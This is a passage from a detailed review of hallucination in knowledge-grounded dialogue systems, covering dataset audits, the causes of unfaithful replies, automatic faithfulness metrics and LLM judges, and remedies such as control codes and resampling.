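Disclosure made up 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. Unsupported facts, some true and some false, were also common. In one exchange, the wizard is given the knowledge that science fiction often explores the consequences of scientific innovation. The wizard recommends the television series *Fringe* as a good example and calls it "Incredibly well written". The knowledge doesn't mention *Fringe*, so both the fact and the opinion are unsupported. More than 70% of the supported replies were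 edification.

A reply can include a disclosure without being a hallucination. One wizard wrote that they were unsure where dragons came from but knew that dragons feature in many cultures' myths, and this reply was labelled as both disclosure and entailment.

### Whether opinions should count

People often talk like this, and it is fair to ask why anyone should call it hallucination. Wizards were told to be fun as well as relevant, and TopicalChat's workers could mark a message as personal knowledge. Much of the 60% therefore comes from people doing what the dataset builders had asked or allowed them to do.

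Dziri and colleagues accept that sharing opinions is natural in conversation, but reply that it often means ignoring the knowledge. In the FaithDial paper, they add that when a wizard takes on a fictitious persona, a system that learns from the conversation can learn to do the same. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) acknowledges that many wizards embellish the evidence with chit-chat and opinions, but argues more narrowly that an agent whose job is to inform people should relay only what the evidence contains.

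The claim that opinions replace the knowledge fits CMU-DoG better than Wizard of Wikipedia. In Wizard of Wikipedia, more than twice as many wizard replies are partly hallucinated as wholly hallucinated, so wizards usually added to the knowledge rather than replacing it. The worry that chatbots will invent lives for themselves has stronger support. When asked what it thought of cinematography, GPT-2 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia replied that it was in school for it and had been "doing the art of photography for over 15 years now". This can't be true of a chatbot, although it might have been true of a human wizard.

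Excusing every disclosure would still leave about 30% of the replies in Wizard of Wikipedia unsupported, 29% in CMU-DoG and 25% in TopicalChat. These estimates assume that the disclosure percentages apply equally to whole and partial hallucinations, which the paper doesn't make clear.

### What the trained generators did

Dziri and colleagues trained three generators on each dataset. GPT-2 takes the knowledge and the dialogue history as one text. DoHA, which builds on BART, has separate attention mechanisms for the two. CTRL is GPT-2 with control codes, extra inputs that steer it towards objective replies that stay close to the knowledge. CTRL's developers had released no code, so the researchers wrote their own version after discussions with them. The same two linguists labelled 200 replies from each trained generator. The table again gives percentages.

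| Dataset | Generator | Wholly hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Both kinds together | Entailment | Uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| | DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| | CTRL | 31.0 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 |
| CMU-DoG | GPT-2 | 75.5 | 6.0 | 81.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| | DoHA | 62.5 | 10.0 | 72.5 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
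| | CTRL | 62.5 | 4.5 | 67.0 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| TopicalChat | GPT-2 | 70.5 | 8.5 | 79.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| | DoHA | 53.0 | 25.0 | 78.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| | CTRL | 48.5 | 16.7 | 65.2 | 12.1 | 20.7 |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-2's overall hallucination rate is 19.2 points above the wizards' 62.0%. The paper's text calls this a rise in "full" hallucination, but the table shows that it is the rise in the overall rate. Full hallucinations rose much more, from 19.7% to 66.0%, while partial ones fell from 42.3% to 15.2%. Most of the wizards' hallucinated replies added to the knowledge they were given, while most of GPT-2's abandoned it. The overall rate therefore understates how far GPT-2 moved from the conversations it was trained on.

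Dziri and colleagues conclude that the generators amplify hallucination in every case except CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia. With 200 replies per cell, that is a little too strong. GPT-2's increases are convincing on all three datasets, at between three and four and a half times their standard errors. DoHA's increase is convincing only on TopicalChat. Its increases of 6.5 and 6.0 points on the other two datasets could easily be chance, as could CTRL's increases of 0.5 and 1.3 points. The samples are also mismatched, because the human replies came from the training data and the generators were answering conversations from the test data.

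CTRL's 36.0% on Wizard of Wikipedia is less of an improvement than it looks, because another 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of the wizards'. Most of CTRL's uncooperative replies copied large chunks of the knowledge, or all of it, whatever the other speaker had said. The copying also shows up in ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that the reply and the knowledge share in the same order. CTRL scored 51.3, the human wizards 36.1 and GPT-2 27.0.

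Two models fail in different ways in a conversation about the film *Mean Girls*. The speaker thinks Rachel McAdams had an even better role as Regina George. CTRL replies that *Mean Girls* is a 2004 comedy directed by Mark Waters, which is faithful but doesn't respond to the speaker's opinion. DoHA agrees with the speaker but adds the unsupported claim that McAdams "was better than Mark Waters!"

The generators also differed in what they made up. GPT-2 and DoHA mostly produced disclosures about themselves, in larger proportions than people did. CTRL's training discouraged the pronouns that disclosures need, but it still hallucinated, mostly by making unsupported statements of fact.

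### Exposure bias

A generator that imitated its training data perfectly would hallucinate as often as the people who wrote that data. Dziri and colleagues suggest four reasons why a real generator might hallucinate more often: exposure bias, the way training treats bad examples, random sampling and behavior learned in pre-training. They left testing all four to later work, though some evidence already existed, mostly from other tasks.

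During training, a generator predicts each word of a human reply from the words the human wrote before it. In use, it predicts each word from its own earlier words. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If one of the generator's words is wrong, it is in a situation that didn't occur in training, and it may rely more on what it has already written than on the knowledge. This could explain why GPT-2 followed a claim about being in school for cinematography with one about 15 years of photography. It can't explain the first claim, which didn't follow from any earlier mistake in the reply.

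The best evidence comes from machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, studied systems that hallucinate when the text to translate is unlike their training data. Switching to minimum risk training, which judges whole sentences and avoids exposure bias, reduced the hallucinations, so they concluded that exposure bias was partly to blame. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) notes that they hadn't directly measured whether the systems relied too much on their own earlier words, which the explanation requires. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that text is better when exposure bias is lower, but acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how much it matters. None of these studies used knowledge-grounded conversations, so exposure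 bias remains a plausible but unproven cause of unfaithful replies.

### Learning from bad examples

The standard way to train a generator is maximum likelihood, which means minimising the log loss on each human reply $u$:

$$-\log p(u \mid K, H).$$

The loss grows without limit as the probability a generator assigns to a training reply approaches zero. The generator therefore has to give some probability to every training reply, including those with invented content.

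Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, illustrate the problem with a bell curve fitted to two clusters of points, one valid and one noise. Minimising the log loss stretches the curve over both, so its peak lands where there is hardly any data. They found a similar problem in a dataset of news headlines, where 35% of the 300 they checked contained facts missing from the article text, such as "Thursday" in a headline about a Microsoft upgrade. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text.

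One remedy is loss truncation, which trains the model normally for a while and then skips the examples with the highest loss. Crowdworkers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Headlines produced by combining loss truncation with a step that keeps only high-probability outputs scored 3.79, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines.

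The FaithDial paper comes closest to testing this in conversation. Dziri and colleagues trained T5, a language model from Google, in several ways and had people judge 200 replies from each version. After ordinary training on Wizard of Wikipedia, the model hallucinated in 55.8% of replies. Loss truncation lowered that to 42.5%, and training on corrected conversations lowered it to 23.2%. In a sample of 500 edited replies from those conversations, 5.6% still contained hallucination. Because the model was the same each time, the results are strong evidence that bad training replies cause a large share of the problem.

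Loss truncation probably helped less than clean data because it is designed for rare, hard-to-predict errors. In Wizard of Wikipedia, most replies are unsupported, and personal chat is probably among the easiest things to predict. One reply from T5 after loss truncation suggests this. When a speaker brought up paramedics, T5 replied, "I'm a nurse and I know a lot about EMS."

T5's hallucination rate of 55.8% is 6 to 19 points below the rate in the human conversations, depending on the count, so a model doesn't always amplify the hallucination in its training data. But after training on corrected conversations, its rate was about four times theirs. These comparisons are rough because the judges and the conversations differed between counts. Still, after nearly all the bad examples were removed, T5 produced a good deal of hallucination that the training replies don't account for.

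### Sampling

A generator assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a decoding method chooses among them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, while beam search looks for a reply that is probable as a whole. Top-k sampling picks at random among the $k$ most probable words. Nucleus sampling picks at random from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to at least a set value, $p$. Dziri and colleagues, who used nucleus sampling with $p=0.6$ throughout the audit, conjecture that generators often give the correct reply the highest probability, but that random sampling then makes them produce a different one.

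The conjecture came from an earlier experiment in *Neural Path Hunter*, where Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 on OpenDialKG, a dataset in which the knowledge consists of short facts such as who wrote a book. Annotators judged 300 replies from each decoding method and found hallucination in about 21% of replies with greedy decoding, 26% with beam search, 32% or 33% with nucleus sampling and 40% with top-k sampling. Even here, more randomness did not always bring more hallucination, since nucleus sampling did no better with $p=0.5$ than with $p=0.9$, which allows more randomness.

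Two other studies also suggest that nucleus sampling produces less faithful replies than beam search. *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (2023) repeated the comparison on OpenDialKG with 200 replies per method. The most common type of hallucination occurred in 8.8% of replies with beam search and about 15% with nucleus sampling. Shuster and colleagues found that nucleus sampling with a low $p$ matched beam search for similarity to human replies, but had a noticeably lower Knowledge F1.

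The most direct later test gave a different answer for most models. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination In Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, trained four models on FaithDial's corrected conversations and used a classifier to estimate the percentage of faithful replies. The last column shows the results when the system samples several replies and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per word.

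| Model | Beam search | Nucleus sampling | Nucleus sampling, most probable reply kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.0 | 91.2 | 97.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.6 | 93.8 | 98.2 |
| OpenLlama 3B | 68.3 | 95.7 | 98.6 |
| T5 base | 99.3 | 87.7 | 95.3 |

Beam search was much better than sampling for T5 and much worse for the other three models. It's unclear why. A classifier judged the replies, and it might be biased towards some styles. The same models also gave mixed results on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, though most of the gaps were smaller.

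The results support part of the conjecture. Wan and colleagues found that faithful replies had higher average probability than hallucinated ones in all four models, and keeping the most probable of several samples helped in every row of the table. The correlations between probability and hallucination were modest, from -0.17 to -0.27. The generator is more likely to rank a faithful reply near the top, but beam search doesn't reliably find it.

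*Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) compared decoding methods for long answers written from retrieved documents. As the standard of support became stricter, scores for correct answers fell less with beam search than with greedy decoding or nucleus sampling, but the results suggest that beam search also copies more.

### What the model learned earlier

A language model is pre-trained on large amounts of internet text before it is trained on these conversations. Dziri and colleagues suspect that biases from that text ultimately shape its replies. They don't test this, and doing so would be hard without pre-training the same model on different text.

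Later work on instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, suggests how a model's memory could interfere. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that models at first rely more on the text in their prompts during instruction tuning, then less as it continues. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also found that instruction tuning can make models worse at finding and understanding information in text that a user supplies.

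*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises a likely mechanism. When a model can already answer many of its training examples from memory, training reinforces that memory, and the model learns to ignore the supplied text. If the same thing happens in conversation, a training reply could be entirely faithful and still not teach a model to use the supplied text, because the model could have produced the reply from memory. The same conversation might then be a good training example for GPT-2 and a bad one for a larger model that has memorised more of Wikipedia.

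## Can automatic measures tell a faithful reply from an unfaithful one?

Most of the hallucination rates so far come from people who compared each reply with the knowledge it was given. That is slow and expensive, so researchers have built programs to do it. The measures in use in 2021 and 2022 could often tell which of two systems hallucinated more, but they were unreliable on single replies, mainly because they gave high scores to replies that copied the wording of the knowledge. Language models have since done better, but researchers have tested them mostly on summaries and question answering. In one small test from October 2026, two of them missed nearly all of a recent model's errors.

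The measures fall into five families.

| Family | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The knowledge and the reply | A score for shared words or sequences of words |
| Embedding similarity | The knowledge and the reply, turned into vectors | A score for how closely the vectors match |
| Q² | The knowledge and the reply | A score for how often questions about the reply get the same answer from the knowledge |
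| Entailment classifier | The knowledge as premise, the reply as hypothesis | A label: entailment, contradiction or neutral |
| Language-model judge | Written rules, the knowledge, the reply and often the dialogue history | A label or rating, usually with a reason |

### Shared words and similar meanings

Knowledge F1 belongs to the word-overlap family, and a made-up example shows its weakness. The knowledge is "The bridge opened in 1937 and is red." Reply A gets the year wrong: "The bridge opened in 1973 and is red." Reply B is "That crossing was inaugurated during the 1930s." Dropping the articles leaves seven words in the knowledge, seven in reply A and six in reply B. Reply A shares six words with the knowledge and reply B shares none, so

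$$F1_A=\frac{2\times 6}{7+7}=\frac{6}{7}\approx 0.86,\qquad F1_B=\frac{2\times 0}{6+7}=0.$$

Reply A scores 0.86 although it is unfaithful to the source, and reply B scores 0 although the source supports it. Changing the pass mark can't help, because any mark low enough for B to pass also lets A pass. BLEU and ROUGE-L, two older scores that reward shared sequences of words, have the same problem, since reply A keeps "bridge opened in" and "and is red".

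Embedding measures are meant to compare meanings instead. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on its context, then measures how closely the vectors in one text match those in the other. "Crossing" and "bridge" should have similar vectors, so reply B would no longer score zero. But 1937 and 1973 also appear in similar sentences, so replacing one with the other probably changes the score very little.

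### Asking questions about the reply

Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *$Q^{2}$*, started from a different idea. If a reply states a fact, a question about that fact should get the same answer from the knowledge as from the reply. Their program works in five steps:

1. It marks every named entity and noun phrase in the reply as a possible answer.
2. For each phrase, a language model writes five questions that the phrase should answer.
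3. A question-answering model tries the questions on the reply itself. The program throws out any question that doesn't lead back to the original phrase, along with questions that have "I" or "you" as their subject or mention "my" or "your". It keeps the highest-ranked question that is left.
4. The question-answering model looks for an answer in the knowledge, and can report that there is none.
5. The program compares the two answers.

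Write $a^r$ for the answer from the reply and $a^k$ for the answer from the knowledge. An entailment classifier reads the question followed by each answer, and the question's score is

$$s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a^r \text{ and } a^k \text{ are identical, or } a^k \text{ entails } a^r,\\ 0 & \text{if they contradict each other or the knowledge has no answer},\\ F1(a^r,a^k) & \text{if the classifier calls the pair neutral.}\end{cases}$$

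The reply's score is the average of its questions' scores. The classifier lets the program accept "LA" where the knowledge has "Los Angeles". If no question passes the filter, the program runs the classifier on the whole reply and gives it a score of 1, 0.5 or 0.

One of the replies in their test says that giant pandas are "reliant on vulnerable species". The knowledge describes the panda as a "conservation reliant vulnerable species", so the reply reuses its words but changes the meaning, which an overlap score can't detect. The program generated the question "What are they reliant on?" and found the answer "conservation" in the knowledge. The reply's answer was "vulnerable species", so the program gave the question a score of 0. Readers can check the score by reading the question and both answers.

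To test Q², three of the researchers labelled replies that two chatbots had written for Wizard of Wikipedia. They collected 150 consistent and 150 inconsistent replies from each system, choosing inconsistent ones that read smoothly. With a threshold of 0.5, Q² classified 77.3% of replies correctly, compared with 65.3% for the entailment classifier run on whole replies. Q² flagged 86.7% of the inconsistent replies but also rejected about a third of the consistent ones.

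Q² looked much better when the researchers used it to rank systems. They simulated chatbots in which 5% to 25% of replies were inconsistent, scored 350 replies from each, and compared each measure's ranking with the true one. The average rank correlation was 0.98 for Q², and even plain word overlap reached 0.88, because errors on single replies largely cancel out over hundreds. But the simulated chatbots differed only in how often they were inconsistent. Real ones also differ in how much they copy, and a measure that counts copying as support could easily rank those wrongly.

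The filter in step 3 removes questions about the speaker because Honovich and colleagues wanted to check facts and ignore opinions. In a conversation about colours, a chatbot replied, "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." The knowledge supports only the second sentence. The program generated the question "What is purple?", compared "my favorite color" with the knowledge, and lowered the reply's score. Honovich and colleagues count this as a mistake by their measure, since the reply used its knowledge faithfully. Under the definition in the FaithDial paper, the reply is a partial hallucination and should score lower. Since disclosures account for about half the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, the two standards can give very different totals for the same replies.

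Q² also has more trouble with ordinary conversation than with the selected replies. It found no usable question for 6–8% of the selected replies, but for about 20% of randomly chosen ones, many of them chit-chat. Pronouns also cause trouble, because a question about "he" is no use if the name occurs only earlier in the conversation.

### Testing the measures on 12,000 replies

BEGIN is a larger test. For the 2022 version, described in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues trained four generators (GPT-2, T5, DoHA and CTRL) on each of three datasets (Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat). They collected 12,288 replies, with at least 1,000 from each pairing of generator and dataset. Three annotators read each reply with its knowledge and the previous message and chose one of the three labels described earlier, and the majority label became the final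 one. Their agreement was 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, well above that of the first version.

They found 23.5% of the replies fully attributable, 70.1% not attributable and 6.4% generic. A useful measure has to reproduce those labels from the text alone.

Word overlap, embedding similarity and Q² did not separate faithful replies from unfaithful ones well. On average, all of them scored attributable replies higher than other replies, but the ranges overlapped heavily. The overlap and embedding measures also tended to score generic replies below unattributable ones, so a chatbot would get a worse score for admitting ignorance than for making something up. Q² did not distinguish generic replies from unattributable ones.

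Dziri and colleagues report F1 for entailment classifiers, calculated here from labels rather than word overlap. For each label, precision is the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are correct, recall is the share of replies that should have the label that the classifier gives it to, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives the average F1 over the three labels, as a percentage, for two language models trained on different data.

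| Training data | T5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, general pairs of sentences | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| DNLI, pairs from conversations between people with assigned personas | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| AugWow, synthetic replies for fact-checking dialogue | 37.8 | 29.7 |
| BEGIN's own adversarial set | 45.9 | 41.1 |
| MNLI, then the adversarial set | 45.3 | 45.2 |

No classifier had an average F1 above 46%. This average gives the rare generic label as much weight as the common unattributable one, so it differs from the share of replies classified correctly. A program that called every reply unattributable would be right about 70% of the time but have an average F1 of about 27%. The two classifiers trained on DNLI had an average F1 no higher than that program's. Individual annotators had a precision of 96.4% against the majority label, though this figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote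 counted toward the majority.

The low scores in the first three rows are partly due to how the researchers matched the labels. They treated "entailment" as attributable, "contradiction" as unattributable and "neutral" as generic. But most hallucinations add something to the knowledge without contradicting it, so their correct entailment label is neutral. A classifier that gave this label was marked wrong because neutral counted as generic. Asking only whether the knowledge entails the reply would have been a fairer test of these classifiers.

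### Making unsupported replies on purpose

The adversarial set avoids the mismatch by training on BEGIN's own three labels. It has about 8,000 examples, most of which a program made or chose automatically. To produce unsupported replies that still resemble the knowledge, the researchers altered knowledge sentences from Wizard of Wikipedia in one of three ways:

- they swapped the subject and the object;
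- they replaced up to two verbs with other verbs in the same tense;
- they replaced up to two named entities with others of the same type, taken from other conversations.

GPT-2 then wrote a reply from the altered sentence, and the researchers paired that reply with the original sentence. If the year in the bridge sentence was changed to 1964, GPT-2 might write that the bridge opened in 1964, which the original doesn't support. The set also includes human replies that the researchers negated, ones with adjectives replaced by their opposites, and ones based on different knowledge. The last kind came from conversations that began with the same topic, so a classifier couldn't reject them on subject matter alone.

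Human replies in this dataset are often unsupported, so the researchers used as attributable examples only those that had no first-person pronouns and drew at least a quarter of their words from the knowledge. But this screen also removes supported replies in completely different words, such as Reply B in the bridge example. The resulting training set includes unsupported replies that closely resemble the knowledge, which should help the classifier, but no supported replies that don't resemble the knowledge at all.

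### Copying gets a better score than support

To find out what influenced the measures' scores, Dziri and colleagues then sorted the replies into low, medium and high groups by density, the average length of the copied stretches. In the bridge example, reply A copies two stretches of three words each and reply B copies none.

Copying from the knowledge raised the scores of supported and unsupported replies alike. On every overlap measure, every embedding measure and Q², unsupported replies that copied heavily scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased. Classifiers showed a similar bias. When the wording was copied, they recognised supported replies much more often but were usually worse at catching unsupported ones.

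Q² was less affected than the other scores. Among paraphrased replies, it was the only one that still clearly separated supported replies from unsupported ones.

It is risky to use a measure that rewards copying to compare two generators with different styles. If one generator copies its knowledge and adds an invented clause, while the other restates the knowledge accurately in new words, the first is likely to score higher. Similarly, a generator tuned to raise such a score can do so by copying more, without becoming more faithful.

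### Why the measures fail on long knowledge

All the measures gave higher scores to replies from Wizard of Wikipedia than to replies from CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, where the knowledge is much longer. In those two datasets, supported replies scored almost the same as unsupported ones. The F1 of RoBERTa trained on MNLI on attributable replies was 10 points lower in TopicalChat than in Wizard of Wikipedia.

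Word overlap gives a faithful reply a lower score when the knowledge is longer, because the formula penalises the reply for all the knowledge it didn't mention. A 15-word reply copied word for word from 27 words of knowledge, the average in Wizard of Wikipedia, scores $2\times15/(15+27)$, or 71%. If it were copied from 271 words, the average in TopicalChat, it would score $2\times15/(15+271)$, or 10%, despite being just as faithful. Using precision alone would remove that penalty, but it would also raise the scores of unsupported replies, since a long text contains more of the common words that any reply uses.

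Entailment classifiers also fail because they learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, which are very different from long documents. Researchers first noticed this problem in summaries. It probably accounts for much of the drop, but BEGIN can't isolate it because the three datasets also differ in subject and style, and three are too few to separate those differences from length.

### A detector from 2025

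A common remedy is to split the texts into pieces and check each one. In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) ran two existing entailment models on windows of 320 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They then trained a small classifier on the highest and average scores across the windows, along with simple features such as word overlap and text length. They tested it on HaluEval, a benchmark that mixes generated hallucinations with examples labelled by people.

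| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 98.4 | 97.4 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Summaries | 71.2 | 85.1 | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| Dialogue | 70.6 | 77.6 | 73.9 | 72.6 |

Dialogue was the hardest task by every measure in the table. Goswami and Kurra attribute this to the windows, which can leave out earlier messages needed to understand a pronoun or an indirect answer. This explanation is plausible but untested. The near-perfect result on question answering is somewhat suspect, because a detector with access to text length can do well if the generated wrong answers tend to be longer or shorter than the right ones.

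The detector also estimates its own confidence, so it can skip replies when its confidence is low. When it skipped the least certain 10% of dialogue replies, its precision rose from 70.6% to 78.3%, but its F1 fell slightly, to 72.4%. These figures imply that recall fell from 77.6% to about 67%, meaning the detector missed about a third of the hallucinations in the replies it judged.

### Language models as judges

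A language-model judge is a model prompted with the rules, the knowledge and the reply. It needs no special training and can in principle correctly classify an inauguration during the 1930s as consistent with an opening in 1937.

Language-model judges clearly improve on word-overlap measures. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared both with human labels of factual correctness. ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, was usually right when it flagged a hallucination but missed many, and a language-model judge caught far more. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) had people rate answers from 1 to 5. For short answers, a language model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.815, the highest figure for any single measure on question answering. A model they trained to combine several measures agreed with people better than the individual measures did in every domain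 tested, including questions about conversations. However, their raters compared each answer with a reference answer, which is easier than checking it against a passage.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) gives a clearer picture of how well judges check text against a source. Its best judge was OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on its high-effort setting. Measured against human labels on FaithBench, a collection of model-written summaries, o3-mini had a balanced accuracy of 84%, which is the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful texts. It flagged fewer hallucinations than people did. Combining several judges didn't improve on its result.

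*Listen to the Layers* (2026) also reports a figure of 84%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it measures something else. Write $\kappa_{GH}$ for the agreement between Gemini and people, and $\kappa_{HH}$ for the agreement between two people. The 84% is the average of

$$\frac{\kappa_{GH}}{\kappa_{HH}}$$

over several tasks, one of which is summarising chats. If two people agreed at 0.6, a judge with this ratio would agree with them at only about 0.5. The ratio is informative about whether a judge can stand in for one more annotator, but it can be high when everybody agrees poorly.

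Human labels have errors too, so a judge that disagrees with a label is sometimes right. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older sets of labelled summaries. The models matched the existing labels 86% to 89% of the time. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 summaries on which the two models and the label did not all agree.

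The reviewers sided with the two models more often when the models reported a hallucination than when they reported none. In 44 cases, both models found a hallucination in a summary labelled consistent in the dataset, and the reviewers agreed with the models in 43. In 40 cases, both models found nothing wrong with a summary labelled hallucinated, and the reviewers agreed with them in only 27. When two judges both report a hallucination, it seems worth taking seriously. Their agreement that a summary is consistent is weaker evidence, which fits the leniency of o3-mini. But the reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have persuaded them, and nobody reviewed the summaries on which both models and the dataset agreed.

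*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on turning structured facts into sentences, reports the most worrying result for current systems. People and two automatic judges checked outputs from T5-Large and the far newer Nemotron-3-Ultra. The table shows how many of the unfaithful outputs each judge found and how well it agreed with people, where 0 means chance agreement.

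| Generator | Unfaithful outputs | DeepSeek found | GLM found | Kappa, DeepSeek | Kappa, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 | -0.03 |

The paper explains this by saying that the judges agree where there are real errors and raise false alarms where there are none. That doesn't fit its own table very well, since people found nine errors in Nemotron's outputs and the judges missed at least eight of them. A more natural reading is that the newer model's errors are subtler. Nine errors is a very small sample, and some of the human labels could be wrong. Still, a judge that catches an old generator's errors may be nearly useless on a new one's, so anyone using a judge should check it against human judgments of replies from the system in question.

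None of these tests used replies like those in Wizard of Wikipedia, which mix facts, opinions and small talk in the same sentence. Even people find ordinary chats hard to judge. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), annotators labelled 800 replies from real conversations with chatbots and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.591. Because these were general chats, the annotators often had no single passage to check against. Agreement was much higher in the audit of Wizard of Wikipedia, where annotators had one short knowledge sentence and firm rules.

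### The rules have changed

A classifier's standard of faithfulness comes from its training data. A judge's standard is written in its prompt, and anybody can change it.

*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether judges favour their own output, used a fairly loose rule for faithfulness. Under its prompt, a response is unfaithful only if it clearly contradicts the context, or if it isn't based on the context when the task implies it must be. In other tasks, the model may use its own knowledge "even if unverifiable". Whether a wizard's claim to love surfing counts as faithful would depend on whether the judge thinks a friendly chat must be grounded in the context.

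*EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, uses Claude Opus 4.6 to check each whole conversation against everything the assistant had available, including its instructions and the results of any tools it used. The assistant loses marks for inventing a policy, but also for skipping a required confirmation, which isn't hallucination. A conversation can pass without a perfect rating because the benchmark's designers thought that requiring one would fail nearly every system.

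Work on FaithDial has also changed the rule for what counts as faithful. Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026), in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, edited the weights of Dream, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to reduce hallucination. They scored its replies with the FaithDial critic, a classifier that checks the reply against the knowledge, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. The judge was prompted to accept a claim if either the knowledge or the dialogue history supports it. The edit reduced the share of replies marked as hallucinated from 92% to 74% according to the critic, and from 93% to 50% according to the judge.

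The two scores almost agree before the edit and differ by 24 points after it. Claims taken from the dialogue history might explain some of the gap, since the judge would accept them and the critic might not. The judge's prompt also includes the human-written reply, which could lead the judge to reward similarity to that reply instead of support. Under the same prompt, broken or repetitive text counts as hallucination, so an edit that only made Dream more fluent would improve the judge's score. The size of the edit's effect is uncertain even on the critic alone, because a table in the same paper gives the critic's figures for the full test set as 85.9% and 75.4%.

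Accepting support from the history makes sense for some replies, such as the corrected surfing reply, which expresses sympathy for the speaker's fear of sharks. But the history also contains the other speaker's mistakes and the chatbot's own earlier inventions. If a chatbot makes up a hidden cove and mentions it again in the next turn, a judge following this prompt could count the second mention as faithful.

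## Can a model trained on flawed conversations be held to its knowledge?

Training T5 on corrected conversations cut its hallucination rate by more than half. But correcting conversations is a lot of work for people, since the training set of Wizard of Wikipedia contains 73,571 wizard replies. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that leave the conversations unchanged. A program can label unsupported replies or skip them during training. Once the model is trained, a different decoding method can favour words that the knowledge makes more likely.

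These remedies help. Control codes, which have the best evidence from conversations, raised people's ratings of T5's faithfulness from 3.66 to 4.64 out of 5. But every remedy uses an automatic proxy, such as shared words or a shift in probability, to estimate whether the knowledge supports a reply, and the remedy fails when that estimate is wrong.

### Labelling the training replies

Ordinary training gives a model no sign of which human replies the knowledge supports. Control codes supply one. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, by Rashkin and three colleagues at Google, describes the method, and the CTRL generator in the audit was a rewritten version of it. It works in four steps:

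1. A program runs three checks on every human reply in the training data. It looks for first-person singular pronouns from a word list, calculates the share of the reply's words that occur in the knowledge, and asks a RoBERTa entailment classifier whether the knowledge entails the reply.
2. It turns the results into three tags. The reply is in the first person or not, its share of words from the knowledge is high, medium or low (each covers a third of the training replies), and it is entailed or not. "Neutral" and "contradiction" both count as not entailed.
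3. The tags go in front of the knowledge and the dialogue history, and the model learns to predict the human reply from all of them.
4. When the chatbot is in use, there is no human reply to check. The system always sets the tags for a grounded reply: no first person, high overlap, entailed.

Write $g$ for the tags. The training loss for a reply of $T$ words is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, K, H, g).$$

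Only $g$ is new. The model still learns to write the invented replies because they count towards the loss, but it can learn to write them only after certain tags. According to the program's checks, 44% of the training replies are in the first person and only 23% are entailed by the knowledge.

Each tag also improves results on the other checks. On development conversations, the classifier labelled 44.4% of T5's replies as entailed when no tags were set. That share rose to 65.1% with only the tag against the first person, 80.0% with only the entailment tag, and 89.4% with all three. It makes sense that the tag against the first person helps, since about half of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia are disclosures.

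### Drawing again until a reply passes

Rashkin and colleagues also tried a method that needs no retraining. The system samples a reply and runs the same three checks on it. If it fails, the system samples another, up to ten. The table gives the results for T5 on topics that also occur in the training data. The first two columns are percentages of replies, and the last two are average human ratings from 1 to 5.

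| Version of T5 | Predicted as entailed | Not in the first person | Faithfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.1 | 51.1 | 3.66 | 4.84 |
| Control codes | 89.0 | 99.7 | 4.64 | 4.66 |
| Resampling | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.14 | 4.77 |
| Both | 94.0 | 99.8 | 4.42 | 4.82 |

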